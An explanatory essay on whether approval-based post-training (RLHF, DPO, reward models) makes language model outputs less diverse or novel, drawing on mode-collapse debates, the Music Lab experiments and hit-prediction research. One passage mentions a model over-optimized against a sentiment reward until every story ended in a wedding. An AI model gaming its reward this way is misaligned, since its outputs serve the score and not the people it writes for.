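# Does training language models on predicted human approval make their outputs less novel?

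## What approval training does and what counts as novelty

A large language model writes text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next ones. The makers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it again to give answers that people approve of. For much of this second phase, developers replace human readers with another model, trained on past human judgements to predict how much people would like each new answer, and they train the assistant to give answers with high predicted approval. Since 2022, users and researchers have complained that assistants trained this way repeat themselves, telling the same few jokes and picking the same "random" number. Whether predicted approval causes the repetition depends on which step of training one looks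 at, and whether it makes the outputs less novel depends on what one compares them with.

### From raw text to an assistant

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) opens with an assistant's replies to the request "Tell me a joke about coffee." In all five attempts, the assistant tells the same joke, a pun in which the coffee goes to the police because it "got mugged".

Approval training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given the line about coffee, a base model continues the text rather than treating it as a request, so it may produce a joke, a second request, or the rest of a forum thread containing that line. When it does produce a joke, the joke varies between attempts because the training text contains many coffee jokes and the model assigns some probability to each.

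Post-training is everything developers then do to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Somebody writes a good reply to the coffee request, and training raises the probability of that reply, token by token. After SFT, a request for a joke reliably produces a joke. If most of the example writers favoured puns in question-and-answer form, the model will probably produce one of those, so its range of outputs can narrow somewhat before anyone has compared two answers.

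Next, the model writes two coffee jokes and a judge picks one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on how companies collect these judgements, Lambert notes that teams often reduce the scale to a winner and a loser before training. A judge who finds the "mugged" pun slightly easier to get than a joke about cold brew taking a gap year then leaves the same record as one who prefers a fine joke to gibberish. Lambert also points out that the winner only has to beat the alternative, so it may not be a good answer.

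From many such records developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early case: labelers chose between two summaries of a post, and the reward model learned to predict the choice. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

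If joke A scores one point more than joke B, the formula predicts that 73% of judgements will favour A. If A leads by a tenth of a point, it predicts 52.5%, close to an even split.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes a joke, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring jokes more probable and low-scoring ones less so. OpenAI ran a million rounds of this for its summaries. The process can drift into strange text that scores well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was when this stage began. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and a number written β sets its strength. The standard reward model scores one answer at a time, so the fifth telling of the "mugged" joke gets the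 same score as the first, and the score does not reward variety. Only the penalty preserves some of the model's earlier variety, and how much it preserves can be calculated.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same ranked pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the winning joke relative to the losing one, again measured against the reference model. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference optimization.

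In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, not from anyone's opinion of it. This suits arithmetic, but in writing a program can check only constraints, as in Lambert's example of a goldfish poem in which every sentence must begin with the letter g. A program could confirm that a joke mentions coffee, but not that it is funny. RLVR is useful here mainly as a comparison, because if outputs also narrow under RLVR, predicted approval cannot be the only cause.

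### Who supplies the approval

"Human feedback" describes the current signal only loosely. According to Lambert, professional workforces following detailed written instructions produce the comparison data for the most popular models. He describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as small. Ordinary users also contribute. ChatGPT users have been asked to choose between two answers, and other services offer thumbs up and down buttons. Some companies train on these clicks, while others use them only to compare finished models.

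Language models also judge outputs. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data because of its cost, and nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI judgements those companies use. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no openly released model comes with its full human preference data and collection methods. Outsiders therefore cannot look up what a commercial assistant's raters favoured and have to use public datasets, which may differ from the private ones.

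A newer method replaces the overall verdict with a checklist. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a strong language model writes criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a substitute for expert supervision. A language-model judge then applies the criteria, and the result becomes the reward. A checklist for the coffee request might require that the joke mention coffee, have a punchline and avoid giving offence, and the "mugged" pun would pass every time. A checklist could also include originality, but someone would have to think to add it.

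### Diversity, similarity and novelty

Complaints that assistants "all sound the same" run together four quantities, each of which needs its own comparison.

| Quantity | What to compare | What sameness looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity for one prompt | One model's repeated answers to one request | Five requests for a coffee joke, five "mugged" puns |
| Diversity across prompts | One model's answers to different requests | Jokes about coffee, cats and physics all follow one template |
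| Similarity between models | Different models' answers to one request | Assistants from three companies give the same pun |
| Novelty | Answers and the work that already exists | The pun is already in joke collections |

"Diversity" without further description will mean the first of these.

The best-known early study of AI jokes, Jentzsch and Kersting's *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), found several kinds of sameness at once, which may be one reason people confuse them. The researchers collected 1,008 jokes by asking ChatGPT for a joke in ten different wordings, with a new conversation each time. About 90% were versions of the same 25 jokes, and four of those made up roughly half the total, which is low diversity for what amounts to one prompt. Ordinary web searches turned up all 25 jokes word for word, which is low novelty and could not have been established by counting repetitions.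 When the researchers asked for jokes on particular subjects, the replies about a cat, a physics student and a machine-learning algorithm all began "Why did the", so the form varied little across prompts even where the topic did. They had no access to the model's earlier versions, so they could not determine which part of the training was responsible.

In a comedy-writing test in *Persona Generators* (2026), jokes that newer systems wrote with standard prompting methods still clustered around a few themes, including skeletons, atoms and a snail at a car dealership. A joke about atoms was also fourth on the 2023 list.

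Someone who uses only one model can't see how similar its outputs are to those of other models. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports results for six models on the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its output. Nineteen words were among the top thirty of at least three models, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families. Approval training might explain this overlap, but so might the large amount of training text that different companies' models share.

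Psychologists usually define creativity as a combination of novelty and value, where value means being good or useful for a purpose. Some also include surprise in the definition. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that rewards novelty, surprise and utility. Jokes show why the definition needs both novelty and value. ChatGPT's joke about a cat that raised a paw to catch a snowflake may well have been new, but Jentzsch and Kersting remark that it has no comic element. The joke about the scarecrow who wins an award for being outstanding in his field works as a pun, but most English speakers have already heard it.

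Diversity and novelty can also change independently. Suppose a model used to tell twenty different coffee jokes, all from a joke book, and now tells only one, which nobody has told before. Its outputs have become much less diverse but more novel. If a model instead goes from inventing twenty jokes to reciting twenty different ones from the book, its outputs are as diverse as before but no longer novel. A researcher who compared those outputs only with one another would miss the loss of novelty.

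A measured loss of diversity therefore supports a claim about novelty only with a further argument. The most promising argument uses typicality, meaning how probable a text is under a base model. If training concentrates outputs on the most typical answers, they are likely to resemble what people have already written, but there is no reason to expect this if it concentrates them on an arbitrary answer. Value also has to be checked separately, because random strings of letters are both diverse and novel. Some researchers therefore measure quality-filtered diversity, which counts only outputs that meet a standard of correctness or quality.

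### The 2022 post that blamed RLHF

Much of the concern goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, written by a pseudonymous researcher known as Janus. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF". Janus borrowed "mode collapse" from research on an earlier kind of generative model, and the term now means a severe loss of diversity, in which most samples are versions of one or a few answers.

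The post compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply each time, that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on a single token. When Janus rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue, the text tended to return to the same closing sentence. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before each draw, to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before any useful variety returned. When Janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter, however, its random numbers were fairly evenly distributed.

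OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus added a correction to the top of the post and published it separately as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, citing several credible sources and an OpenAI side note about a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback data. OpenAI soon released the details, which a commenter quoted under the update. The method, called FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Human approval still shaped the model, because labelers chose which outputs it would imitate, but the method did not use reinforcement learning against a score. Janus kept the observations, withdrew the claim that RLHF explained them in this model, and still held that RLHF causes collapse too.

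RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. When asked which models had written the top-rated samples, Jan Leike of OpenAI said the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied a narrowness that RLHF had created. Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained them.

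Conjecture researchers then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, they reported that the fixation on 97 was absent and that, across several prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread). Commenters objected that davinci was the wrong base model for the comparison, because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both descend from code-davinci-002. This flaw also affects Janus's main comparison. The researchers added code-davinci-002 and said that their observations changed little. A commenter also objected to the use of entropy, since a model can have many options at every token and still end every story the same way. The example was an OpenAI model that was trained too hard against a score for positive sentiment and ended all its stories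 in wedding parties. The researchers agreed that mode collapse is hard to measure, and later noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy after RLHF.

The random-choice problem has persisted. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts calling for an even choice among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the most likely option led by over 14 nats, a ratio of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would halve that gap but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper attributes the problem to post-training for instruction following, which includes SFT, so this result does not isolate the effect of training on predicted approval either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that collapse is not universal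 and that, depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can also be more varied than the data they are supposed to match.

### Three questions that can be tested

To test whether the approval signal favours familiar answers, researchers have to compare two equally good answers and check whether judges, or the reward models that imitate them, still favour the more typical one. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency typicality bias and argue that it breaks ties between equally good jokes.

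The second question is whether optimizing the signal narrows the outputs. Answering it requires comparing the same model before and after each stage of training, a comparison missing from the argument over text-davinci-002. The answer doesn't follow from whether the signal favors the familiar. A slight bias toward the familiar may have little effect under a strong KL penalty, and a signal without that bias can still concentrate the outputs on whichever joke scores highest.

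Reduced diversity is a real loss if good answers that the base model could have produced no longer appear, or if thousands of people who ask for an idea all receive the same one. But some of a base model's variety consists of broken sentences, false statements and replies that ignore the request, and nobody is worse off when an assistant stops producing them. Someone who wants one coffee joke also loses nothing by getting the "mugged" one if they have never heard it.

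## Why hits are hard to predict

Training an assistant on predicted approval only makes sense if approval is predictable. Publishers, record labels and film studios have tried to predict it for much longer than AI companies, with their own money at stake, and they often get it wrong. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives some examples. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in three months. By one estimate, major labels lose money on 90% of the artists they sign.

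There are at least three possible reasons. Buyers copy one another, so a product that gets lucky early on can stay ahead. Sales are also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few products sell many times more than the rest, and a forecaster who misses those few has missed much of the money. Finally, people simply like different things, so a test on one audience may say little about another. A real market mixes all three and runs only once, which makes it hard to know whether a hit could have been a flop. (A reward model predicts single judgements, not sales, so only some of this will apply to it.)

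### The Music Lab experiment

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided the last problem by running the same market several times. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people, most of them young Americans, visited a website called Music Lab that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers drew the bands at random from the paying members of a music-hosting site and removed any that toured widely. A college radio DJ and a music editor checked the list and recognized none of the bands. Visitors could play a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it for free.

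The website sent a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, which showed only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs, the same mix of people and no downloads. If a song did well in one world and badly in another, the cause had to be either chance differences in who turned up or the way visitors reacted to one another.

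In experiment 1 the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. In experiment 2 they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

A song's success was its share of all downloads in its world, written *m*. To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, better known from statistics on income. It is based on the average gap between the shares of two randomly chosen songs. For *S* songs whose shares add up to 1,

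$$G = \frac{1}{2S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i - m_j|$$

A value of 0 means that every song had the same share, and a value near 1 means that one song took almost everything.

To measure unpredictability, they compared each song with itself in other worlds. If a song took 2% of downloads in one world and 8% in another, the gap was 6 percentage points. The song's unpredictability is the average gap over all pairs of worlds:

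$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{W}{2}}\sum_{j<k}|m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

Here *W* is the number of worlds, so eight worlds give 28 pairs. The score for the whole experiment is the average over the 48 songs. For comparison, the researchers split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured how much the halves differed when nobody could copy.

| | Experiment 1 (random grid) | Experiment 2 (ranked list) |
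|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Chance of playing the current top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Gini, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini, the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability | above the independent group (p < 0.01) | above the independent group (p < 0.001), and about 50% above experiment 1 |

Every world was more unequal than the independent group, and every world in experiment 2 was more unequal than any in experiment 1. Salganik and Watts compare the difference between the two experiments to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

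The researchers plotted the unpredictability scores without printing the numbers, but the effect of chance can be roughly estimated. Half of the independent group in experiment 1 made about 790 downloads. If all 48 songs had been equally appealing, a song's share of downloads would have differed by about 0.6 percentage points between two groups of that size through chance alone, compared with an average share of 2.1%. Copying increased these differences. The evidence that the ranked list made success even less predictable is weaker, since the 50% increase has a p-value of about 0.06.

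### How far quality still counted

The experiment defines a song's quality as its share in the independent group, that is, how much listeners liked it when they couldn't see what others had chosen. Better songs did better on average. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost anything else could happen.

The best songs were the hardest to predict by share of downloads, because a good song might do moderately well or get far more downloads than any other. When success was measured by rank, the middling songs were hardest to predict, since they could easily change places. The order was quite stable once luck averaged out. A song's average rank across the eight worlds of experiment 1 correlated at 0.93 with its average rank in experiment 2. But a record company can't average out luck this way, because it releases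 a song in only one world.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that experts may fail to predict hits even when they judge quality well and know what people like, because when people copy each other, success depends on more than their existing preferences. They also suspect, plausibly, that copying is stronger outside the laboratory, where advertising and reviews play a part, but the experiment did not test this.

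### False popularity and a second audience

*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, tested the effect of false popularity information. After a normal start, the researchers reassigned the download counts in reverse order in two worlds, so the most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the lowest count and the least popular appeared at the top with the highest. The false counts weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

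However, the false ranking did not hold. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reexamined the pairs of songs that had swapped places. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had put the worse song ahead. In all 20, the better song then gained ground, and in most it got more new downloads than the worse song despite showing a lower count. Among later visitors, even the best song, which had restarted from the bottom of the list, beat the worst song by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

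His explanation is that copying has to be very strong for a mistake to last. A worse option keeps its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share so far. Suppose 15% of people would choose it on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If the next group's rate is halfway between those two figures, 55% choose it. The combined share falls to 75%, so the group after that sees a weaker signal and the lead shrinks further.

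Song rankings in the original Music Lab worlds also moved closer to quality over time. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and correlated the song rankings with quality. In experiment 1, the average correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half, close to the 0.79 expected from independent listeners. In experiment 2, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against 0.75 for independent listeners, though the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds. He then ran a new experiment with pairs of pictures, songs and texts until the shares settled, and the better option won every time.

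This is good evidence that copied mistakes fade, but that may not be a general rule about hits. Rankings can converge while the shares stay far apart, and a label's income depends on those shares. Van de Rijt also limits his argument to settings like Music Lab, where every visitor could still find every song. A shop that stops stocking a slow-selling book does not give it time to recover.

The 2,930 participants in the 2009 replication were older than the first group, more of them were men, and more lived outside the United States. The 2008 study used the same independent group, so the two studies' participant totals overlap. Inequality in the replication's two worlds was similar to that in experiment 2. Success was again less predictable than in the independent group, though apparently more predictable than in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts suspect it was more predictable because people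 in the new worlds each played about twice as many songs, which left fewer good songs undiscovered.

The new audience also preferred different songs. Independent preferences in the two groups correlated at only 0.37, although sampling noise must explain some of the difference. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2 but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. So the amount of inequality was more similar across the two audiences than the list of winners was.

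### Films and television

The extremes in real markets are much larger than on a website with 48 songs. The economists Arthur De Vany and W. David Walls studied the box-office revenues of more than 2,000 films in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (1999) and found that the upper end follows a Pareto distribution. In this distribution the chance that a film earns more than some amount *x* falls as a power of *x*:

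$$P(\text{revenue} > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*x*₀ is the lowest revenue to which the formula applies, and a smaller α means more extreme hits. De Vany and Walls concluded that film revenues have infinite variance, which happens when α is 2 or less. The spread in a sample of films then doesn't converge to a fixed value as the sample grows, because a bigger hit eventually appears. If α is 1.5, for example, the top 1% of films earn about 22% of all revenue, so a studio could forecast the other 99% perfectly and still be badly wrong about its income.

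We can't tell what caused a heavy tail from its shape alone. Copying can help to create one, as the ranked list in Music Lab suggests, but Salganik and Watts also describe an older explanation that doesn't require copying. A ticket to the best film costs about the same as a ticket to an average one, so if people broadly agree about which film is best, a small advantage in quality can attract a very large share of the audience.

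Television executives seem well aware that they can't predict hits. In their 1994 study of American network programming, "All hits are flukes", the sociologists William and Denise Bielby found that programmers defended new series by citing the producer's reputation, a familiar genre, or a resemblance to earlier hits. The study examines how people justify decisions and doesn't measure forecasting errors, so it doesn't show how much of a hit's success is luck. It does suggest that people choosing under uncertainty fall back on what is already known, whether or not that works.

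A model trained on last year's hits may not always predict this year's, because the features of hits change over time. *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs* (Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier research on the American charts, in which songs that were too similar to those around them had a harder time climbing. The paper's own data cover more than 500,000 songs released in the UK between 1985 and 2015. Over that period, music as a whole became less happy, but the songs that reached the charts tended to be happier than most. Hits were ahead of the general trend on some features and resembled older music on others.

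### How far a post will spread

Social media gives forecasters far more data than film or television. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that contained links and tried to predict how many retweets each would get. Fewer than 3% reached ten retweets.

The study separates two tasks that people often confuse: forecasting success before anyone has reacted, using only what is known about the post and its author, and extrapolating from the first reactions, which the researchers call "peeking". Peeking usually gives better scores, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to make, because it amounts to predicting that what is popular today will be popular tomorrow.

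Martin and colleagues took the harder task and scored their models by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. Models given only information about the content scored below 0.05. Those given basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, scored close to 0.2. Adding the author's past success raised this to 0.42, or 0.48 on the subset of tweets with complete information. Nothing else they added made much difference.

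More than half of the variation was still unexplained, which could have been due to either luck or missing information. To find out how much might be luck, the researchers simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million accounts. They had complete information about who posted first and how likely each person was to pass the post on. The best possible R² was about 0.93 when all posts were equally catchy, but it fell to 0.60 when catchiness varied by just 15% between posts.

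Prediction gets worse when posts differ in quality, probably because catchier posts only sometimes spread very widely, and the few that do contribute most of the variation. The ceiling on prediction is specific to this simulation, and a more realistic model of Twitter might put it higher or lower.

### Whether more data solves the problem

These limits may come from the data and methods available in 2016. The 2016 study already improved on an earlier Twitter study, which explained only about 34% of the variation. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng 2014) reports strong results for photos on Facebook, with forecasts of relative growth improving as more reshares came in, though using those reshares is peeking. The 2016 study also used crude information about content, such as the website, the topic and a spam score. A current language model could read the linked article.

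Reading the articles might not help a model much. One content measure was the average number of retweets that earlier tweets with the same link had received. That average should reflect whatever makes an article appealing, including qualities no model could describe, but the score stayed below 0.05. The measure was missing for links that nobody had posted before, so a model that reads well might still help with new material.

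Two later studies report accuracy of about 97%. Cabansag and Ntegeka (2025), in *Prediction of Spotify Chart Success Using Audio and Streaming Features*, studied songs that were already in Spotify's American charts, and their best models use the songs' stream counts and past ranks. They report that sound alone also has some predictive power. Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023), in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, used listeners' physiological responses. Their 97% figure comes from a model that used synthetic data. A simpler model with two of the measured responses got 69% of songs right.

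Accuracy is a poor measure when hits are rare. Reisz, Servedio and Thurner (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of homophily and influencer networks on song popularity prediction*, tried to identify the top 1% of songs on the music site last.fm after the first 200 plays. Their model was 98% accurate, but a model that predicted no hits at all would be 99% accurate. Their model found 60% of the hits, and 21% of the songs it predicted to be hits were. In a batch of 10,000 songs with 100 hits, it would find 60 hits and produce about 225 false alarms. This is still far better than picking at random, and a record label could use it to decide which songs to promote. Without information about who was friends with whom, the model found 70% of the hits, but only 14% of its predicted hits were real.

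Forecasts made before release have less data to draw on. The literature review in *Beyond Beats* (2024) describes their accuracy for songs as relatively weak and cites one attempt that was not significantly better than a coin toss. For films, *Data-Driven Portfolio Management for Motion Pictures Industry* (2024) describes a model that uses ChatGPT as an expert, for instance to rate the fame of actors, writers and directors. On 40 films from 2022, its revenue forecasts were off by 17% on average, which would be impressive if it held up on a larger set. The model put six of the 40 films in the wrong revenue class, which is 15% (the paper reports 12.5%). With so few films, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

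The most relevant recent test is from the American media company Comcast. In *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs*, Agah, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rank new films by future popularity, based on descriptions of the films. The films came out six to twelve months after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about their success. For comparison, the researchers also ranked the films by how closely their descriptions resembled those of the 100 most popular titles of the preceding weeks. This ranking put the most popular film first twice as often as random ordering did. Similarity to current hits therefore helps somewhat to predict popularity, so training a model to predict popularity would reward it for using that similarity.

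The largest language model beat the resemblance method by 28% on the same measure, but only when its input also included the cast, the crew and their awards. Without those, it did 17% worse. Agah and colleagues report only relative gains, so their results don't show how often the model picked the winner.

More data has clearly improved forecasts, and there is no reason to think progress has stopped. But much of the improvement comes from using early sales or the past success of the people involved, so forecasters have little to go on before an unknown artist releases a first album. It is also hard to tell how fast forecasts made in advance are improving, because these studies use different data and definitions of a hit.

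### Copying, heavy tails and taste

None of these studies divides unpredictability into three shares that add up to 100%, and this may not be possible, since copying helps produce the heavy tail. Some of them can put a limit on how much one source contributes.

The best estimate for copying comes from an exercise in the 2009 paper. Salganik and Watts imagined an executive who knows exactly how popular each song is among independent listeners and uses those shares to forecast a world where people can copy. This reduced the forecasting error by 16% in experiment 2 and 38% in the replication, compared with assuming that every song gets an equal share. The remaining 84% and 62% are too high as estimates of copying's effect, because they include sampling noise and because the imagined executive ignores how copying widens the top songs' lead, which a sensible forecaster would take into account.

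Reisz and colleagues found that 32.5% of first listens on last.fm came shortly after a friend had played the same song. Copying doesn't account for all of these listens. Friends on the site had much more similar tastes than strangers did, so some of them would have found the song anyway.

The Twitter simulation comes closest to isolating luck, because everyone in it is equally likely to pass on a given post and tastes play no part. In the simulation, luck accounts for about 7% of the variation when posts are equally catchy and about 40% when they differ slightly. This gap shows how much a heavier tail can magnify the same kind of luck. De Vany and Walls show how heavily film earnings depend on the extremes, but not how much of the forecasting error comes from them.

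Disagreement in taste makes one person's choice hard to predict, but it mostly averages out in a large group, as long as people choose independently and the forecaster has tested the right audience. If the forecaster tests the wrong audience, differences in taste can cause serious errors. When Salganik and Watts used a world from the replication to forecast one from experiment 2, the error fell by only 2%, and when they did the reverse, it rose by 3%. Both differences in taste and copying affected these results, and their effects can't be separated here. The other audience's independent preferences predicted outcomes better than its hits did.

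Success also seems more or less predictable depending on what the forecaster has to predict. R² gives most weight to the largest hits, which are the hardest to predict, while a ranking doesn't measure how far ahead the winner is. Cheng found that when the same photo spread separately from several starting points on Facebook, the final numbers of shares differed greatly, but it was still possible to predict which would end up largest.

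## What carries over from hit prediction to reward models

Reward models and film studios both estimate how people will react to a piece of work, and in both cases the estimate affects what gets made. Studios fall back on what has worked before and still miss hits, so one might expect training on predicted approval to produce familiar work and miss the best. That argument has five premises:

1. Predicting a rater's approval is hard for the same reasons as predicting a hit.
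2. Unusual work varies more in quality than familiar work, so more of it is excellent even if it is worse on average.
3. Judges can't tell which unusual work is excellent, or they mark all of it down.
4. Training toward the highest expected score therefore favours familiar work.
5. Users want excellent outputs enough to put up with more failures.

### Averages and tails

Suppose readers give familiar stories an average score of 6, with a standard deviation of 1, and unusual stories an average of 5, with a standard deviation of 3. The scores follow a normal distribution and can go above 10. A system that must choose one kind of story to maximize its expected score will always write the familiar kind. Yet only about 0.1% of familiar stories score above 9, compared with 9% of unusual ones. The best of ten familiar stories will score about 7.5 on average, while the best of ten unusual ones will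 score about 9.6. Even when the best is picked from just two stories, the unusual kind scores slightly higher on average, at 6.7 compared with 6.6.

However, a reward model scores each story the assistant writes during training, not kinds of story. If it could reliably give a high score to an unusual story that readers would give a 10, training would make that story more probable, and maximizing the expected score would lead toward unusual work. The effect on novelty therefore depends largely on how well the reward model distinguishes good unusual stories from bad ones.

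A short calculation shows how well it would have to do this. Suppose its predictions explain a share R² of the variation in readers' scores within each kind, and it picks the story it scores highest out of ten. On average, readers will give that story a score of

$$\mu + 1.54\,\sigma\sqrt{R^2}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that kind of story, and 1.54 is the number of standard deviations by which the best of ten usually exceeds the mean.

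| Variation the reward model can predict | Its pick of ten familiar stories | Its pick of ten unusual stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| All | 7.5 | 9.6 |

Unusual stories overtake familiar ones at about 11%, which is a fairly low standard. The reward model would need to do better than that if it judges unusual stories less accurately than familiar ones, which seems likely when it has learned from fewer of them.

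The way companies collect approval data also makes the tail harder to learn. An unusual story from the example would beat a familiar one about 38% of the time. Some of those wins would be by a wide margin, but a record of winners and losers doesn't include the margin. A reward model can easily learn from such a record that unusual stories tend to lose, but it can learn that a few are superb only if it has enough comparisons to work out what those few have in common.

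### Raters who judge alone

Most of what makes hits unpredictable is missing from approval data. A rater usually compares two answers without any tally of what other people chose, much like a visitor in the independent condition of Music Lab. Salganik and colleagues pointed out that knowing more about the songs or the listeners can't remove the unpredictability that copying creates. A reward model doesn't have this problem, and its forecasts can keep improving with more data until the only errors left come from raters disagreeing with one another or with themselves. (Copying may still have shaped what raters liked before they started work, but that makes their tastes more alike and, if anything, easier to predict.)

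Reward models also don't have to predict outcomes as unequal as film sales. One film can earn thousands of times as much as another, but an answer can only win or lose a comparison, so failing to predict a few winners doesn't mean missing most of the wins.

Differences in taste do carry over to reward models. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists as open questions whether paid raters' judgements match what end users want, and whether disagreement between raters is noise or useful information. The standard deviation of 3 in the example could mean that unusual stories differ in quality, or that some readers love and others hate the same story. In the second case, a reward model could predict the average score perfectly and still steer the assistant away from a story that would delight a minority. Separate forecasts for different readers might fix this.

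### Whether unusual work really has a longer tail

Scientific papers aren't stories, but they allow a very large test because researchers can measure both how unusual a paper is and how often others cite it. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined 661,643 papers from 2001. It counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper in the data had cited together, and it gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 89% of the papers had no such pair. It called the top 1% in each field "highly novel."

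Over the next 15 years, citation counts were 18% more dispersed among highly novel papers than among papers with no new pairs. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of ending up in the least-cited tenth rather than in the middle, and 18% higher odds of reaching the most-cited tenth rather than the middle. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher than those of papers with no new pairs. These figures adjust for the field, the number of references and the number of authors.

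Unusual papers did have a longer tail, but the difference was much smaller than in the example. Raising the odds by 57% turns a 1% chance into roughly 1.6%, whereas the example makes a score above 9 nearly 70 times as likely. Highly novel papers also received 16% more citations on average, so a system that maximized expected citations would have had no reason to avoid them. The true difference in averages may be less favourable to novel papers, because the measure counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years, which probably excluded some failures. Unpublished papers are also missing from the data.

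The timing of citations is more worrying for approval training. When Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, but from the fourth year they were more likely. Much of their success came from citations in other fields, where their odds of being in the top 1% were 95% higher, while they had no clear advantage within their own field. They also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. Raters judge an answer within minutes, and for a technical question the company may well choose specialists in that subject. If an assistant's ideas follow the same pattern as these papers, quick ratings from specialists are a bad way to find the best ones. This probably matters less for jokes, because people rarely find a joke funnier years later.

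Work can also be familiar in most respects and unusual in one. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, 2013) examined 17.9 million papers and measured whether they cited each pair of journals together more or less often than expected by chance. It classed a paper as highly conventional if the paper's median pair was more common than that of most papers. A paper had a novel element if the rarest tenth of its pairs were less common than expected by chance. The table gives the percentage of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits, meaning they reached the top 5% by citations within eight years.

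| | With a novel element | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful combination appeared in only 6.7% of papers. Papers with a novel element but a less conventional base did slightly worse than highly conventional papers with nothing novel in them. A system that learned its preferences from these readers would write mostly familiar material with something odd in it, rather than the most typical thing possible.

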